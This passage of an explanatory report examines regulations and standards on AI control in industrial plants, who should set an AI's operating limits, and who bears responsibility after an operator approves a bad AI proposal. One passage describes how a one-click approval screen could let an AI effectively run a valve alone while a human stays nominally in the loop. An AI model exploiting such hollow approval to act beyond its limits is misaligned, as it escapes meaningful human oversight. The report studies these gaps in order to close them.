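The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, takes effect on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). It has specific rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The regulation requires this boundary but leaves the manufacturer to decide where it lies.

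These rules suit a robot arm better than a tank because they apply to machines, such as the feed pump, and generally not to a chemical plant as a whole. The AI that kept learning in Yokogawa's clean rooms clearly had self-evolving behaviour, but it is less clear whether a frozen policy does. The Commission must add the AI Act's more detailed high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these additions should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

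| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it fix a boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners' guidance | Voluntary | No. Owners should set their own thresholds for leaving AI control |
| IEC 61511 | Established industry standard | Only around the protection, through separation and the tenfold cap |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, without requirements | No. It describes methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary specification | No. Control must be transferable, at a point the designer chooses |
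| Japan's plant-safety guideline | Guidance | No. Owner and supplier set targets for each application |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk rules from December 2027 and August 2028 | No. People must be able to override and stop the system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | No. The manufacturer must define the machine's task and space |

### Who should have the last word

Nothing in these texts would lead the tank's owner to choose 61% over 65%, so the choice depends on who makes the final decision at the plant. If steam prices jump, for example, the production manager might ask for 70% again before anyone has tested the fallback.

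Ford, of Honeywell, predicts that operators will decide how much authority AI gets, and argues that the future of industrial AI depends as much on their trust as on what the technology can do. "Operators" can mean control-room staff or the companies that run plants. If it means the companies, the people who want more output would also decide how much safety margin to give up for it. Control-room staff are a better check, because they know how long it takes to take over from the AI and may be the ones hurt if a takeover fails. But they report to managers who are responsible for production, and at Yokkaichi the operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

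Trust is also a poor guide to operators' own readiness. It grows during the quiet months when their skill fades, so operators who relied on trust alone would tend to accept a wider zone just as they became slower to respond. In addition to trust, Ford asks for explicit rules on what AI may execute and when people or existing automation take precedence.

Koelemij, who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, assumes that every operator, sensor, controller and AI will eventually be wrong. Even an AI that only gives advice changes the risk, because its advice can alter production targets, maintenance priorities and how operators read alarms. Koelemij therefore wants process-safety, cybersecurity and AI specialists to assess the whole path from a digital fault to a physical accident, using shared risk criteria.

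This approach best resists pressure from the production manager because the calculation does not include the price of steam. But pressure can still affect the inputs. If the team enters ten minutes for the takeover instead of the measured 14, the limit rises to 65% and the paperwork looks complete. The manager could also ask for 62%, then 63%, with each increase seeming harmless compared with the last. Koelemij warns about changes that are plausible one at a time but together use up the margin. Every review should therefore start again from the interlock and the latest measurements.

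Formal analysis also takes time, and if a plant requires it for every advisory tool, staff might use tools without declaring them. An AI that tidies shift notes needs much less scrutiny than one that recommends valve positions.

Manufacturing Today objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it doesn't specify which decisions need approval, how fast a person must respond, what evidence that person should see or who is accountable. The production manager could exploit all of these gaps. For example, the green limit could stay at 61% while the AI asks for approval above it on a screen where one click accepts the next hour of proposals. The AI would then in effect be running the valve alone at 70%, even with a human still in the loop.

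Its remedy is to grant authority separately for each type of decision and name an owner for each. That helps only if the owner isn't also trying to meet the production target. For the tank, the owner could be the head of operations, but the safety engineer should be able to refuse a wider zone and take the dispute to someone above them both.

Operators might have more influence by helping to set limits than by approving actions. An operator can contribute far more with a week to study the tank's limit than with two minutes to judge a valve move. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), by MIT Technology Review Insights and sponsored by the industrial software company AVEVA, describes a shift toward setting limits. Sharma and Pursiainen call this role "human-in-command", in which people define the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds and the AI works within them.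 They recommend it mainly for crises, but the limits have to exist before the crisis starts.

### Responsibility after a bad approval

After a spill, the log may show that an operator clicked "accept". Whether the operator is to blame depends on what they could have known and done at the time.

Suppose the AI proposes to divert the inflow into a tank that holds another product. The screen names both products, and the operator is trained and has 20 minutes to decide. If the operator accepts the proposal without reading it, they share responsibility for the ruined batch with whoever built the AI. If the screen had shown only a valve number, more of the responsibility would fall on the people who designed and approved the display.

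Suppose the request arrives when the level is at 78% and rising by 1% a minute. The interlock will act in two minutes, but a takeover takes 14, so the operator's click is a formality. Someone made the mistake months earlier by approving a boundary that left no time to refuse. Similarly, if ten units need a takeover at once and the operator reaches only the first in time, whoever decided that one person could cover 20 units without an automatic response should be held responsible for the other nine.

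HiveMQ's Sharma proposes holding the organisation accountable and, within it, the function that approved the delegation. The approval names the owner and the limits before the AI acts, so nobody has to work them out after an accident. This is a sound default, and it fits CISA's position that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. But the approving function may have relied on a supplier who concealed a known failure, or on a takeover time that someone else had shortened. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that delegating decisions to AI blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners, which naming an owner in the approval doesn't fully prevent.

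How a company assigns blame also affects what operators decide next time. Operators blamed for every bad approval will start refusing good proposals, and those blamed for lost output will accept nearly anything. A fair investigation needs a record of how much time was left when the request arrived, what the screen showed, how many other alarms were active and whether the operator had a workable way to refuse. Most of this is easy to log at the time but very hard to reconstruct later.

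Courts will apply their own rules, whatever the company has written down. In the EU, a new product liability directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective controller could then claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover the plant's own lost production, which is a matter for the supply contract. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer. A plant that retrains the AI itself should therefore have both its lawyers and its engineers review the change.
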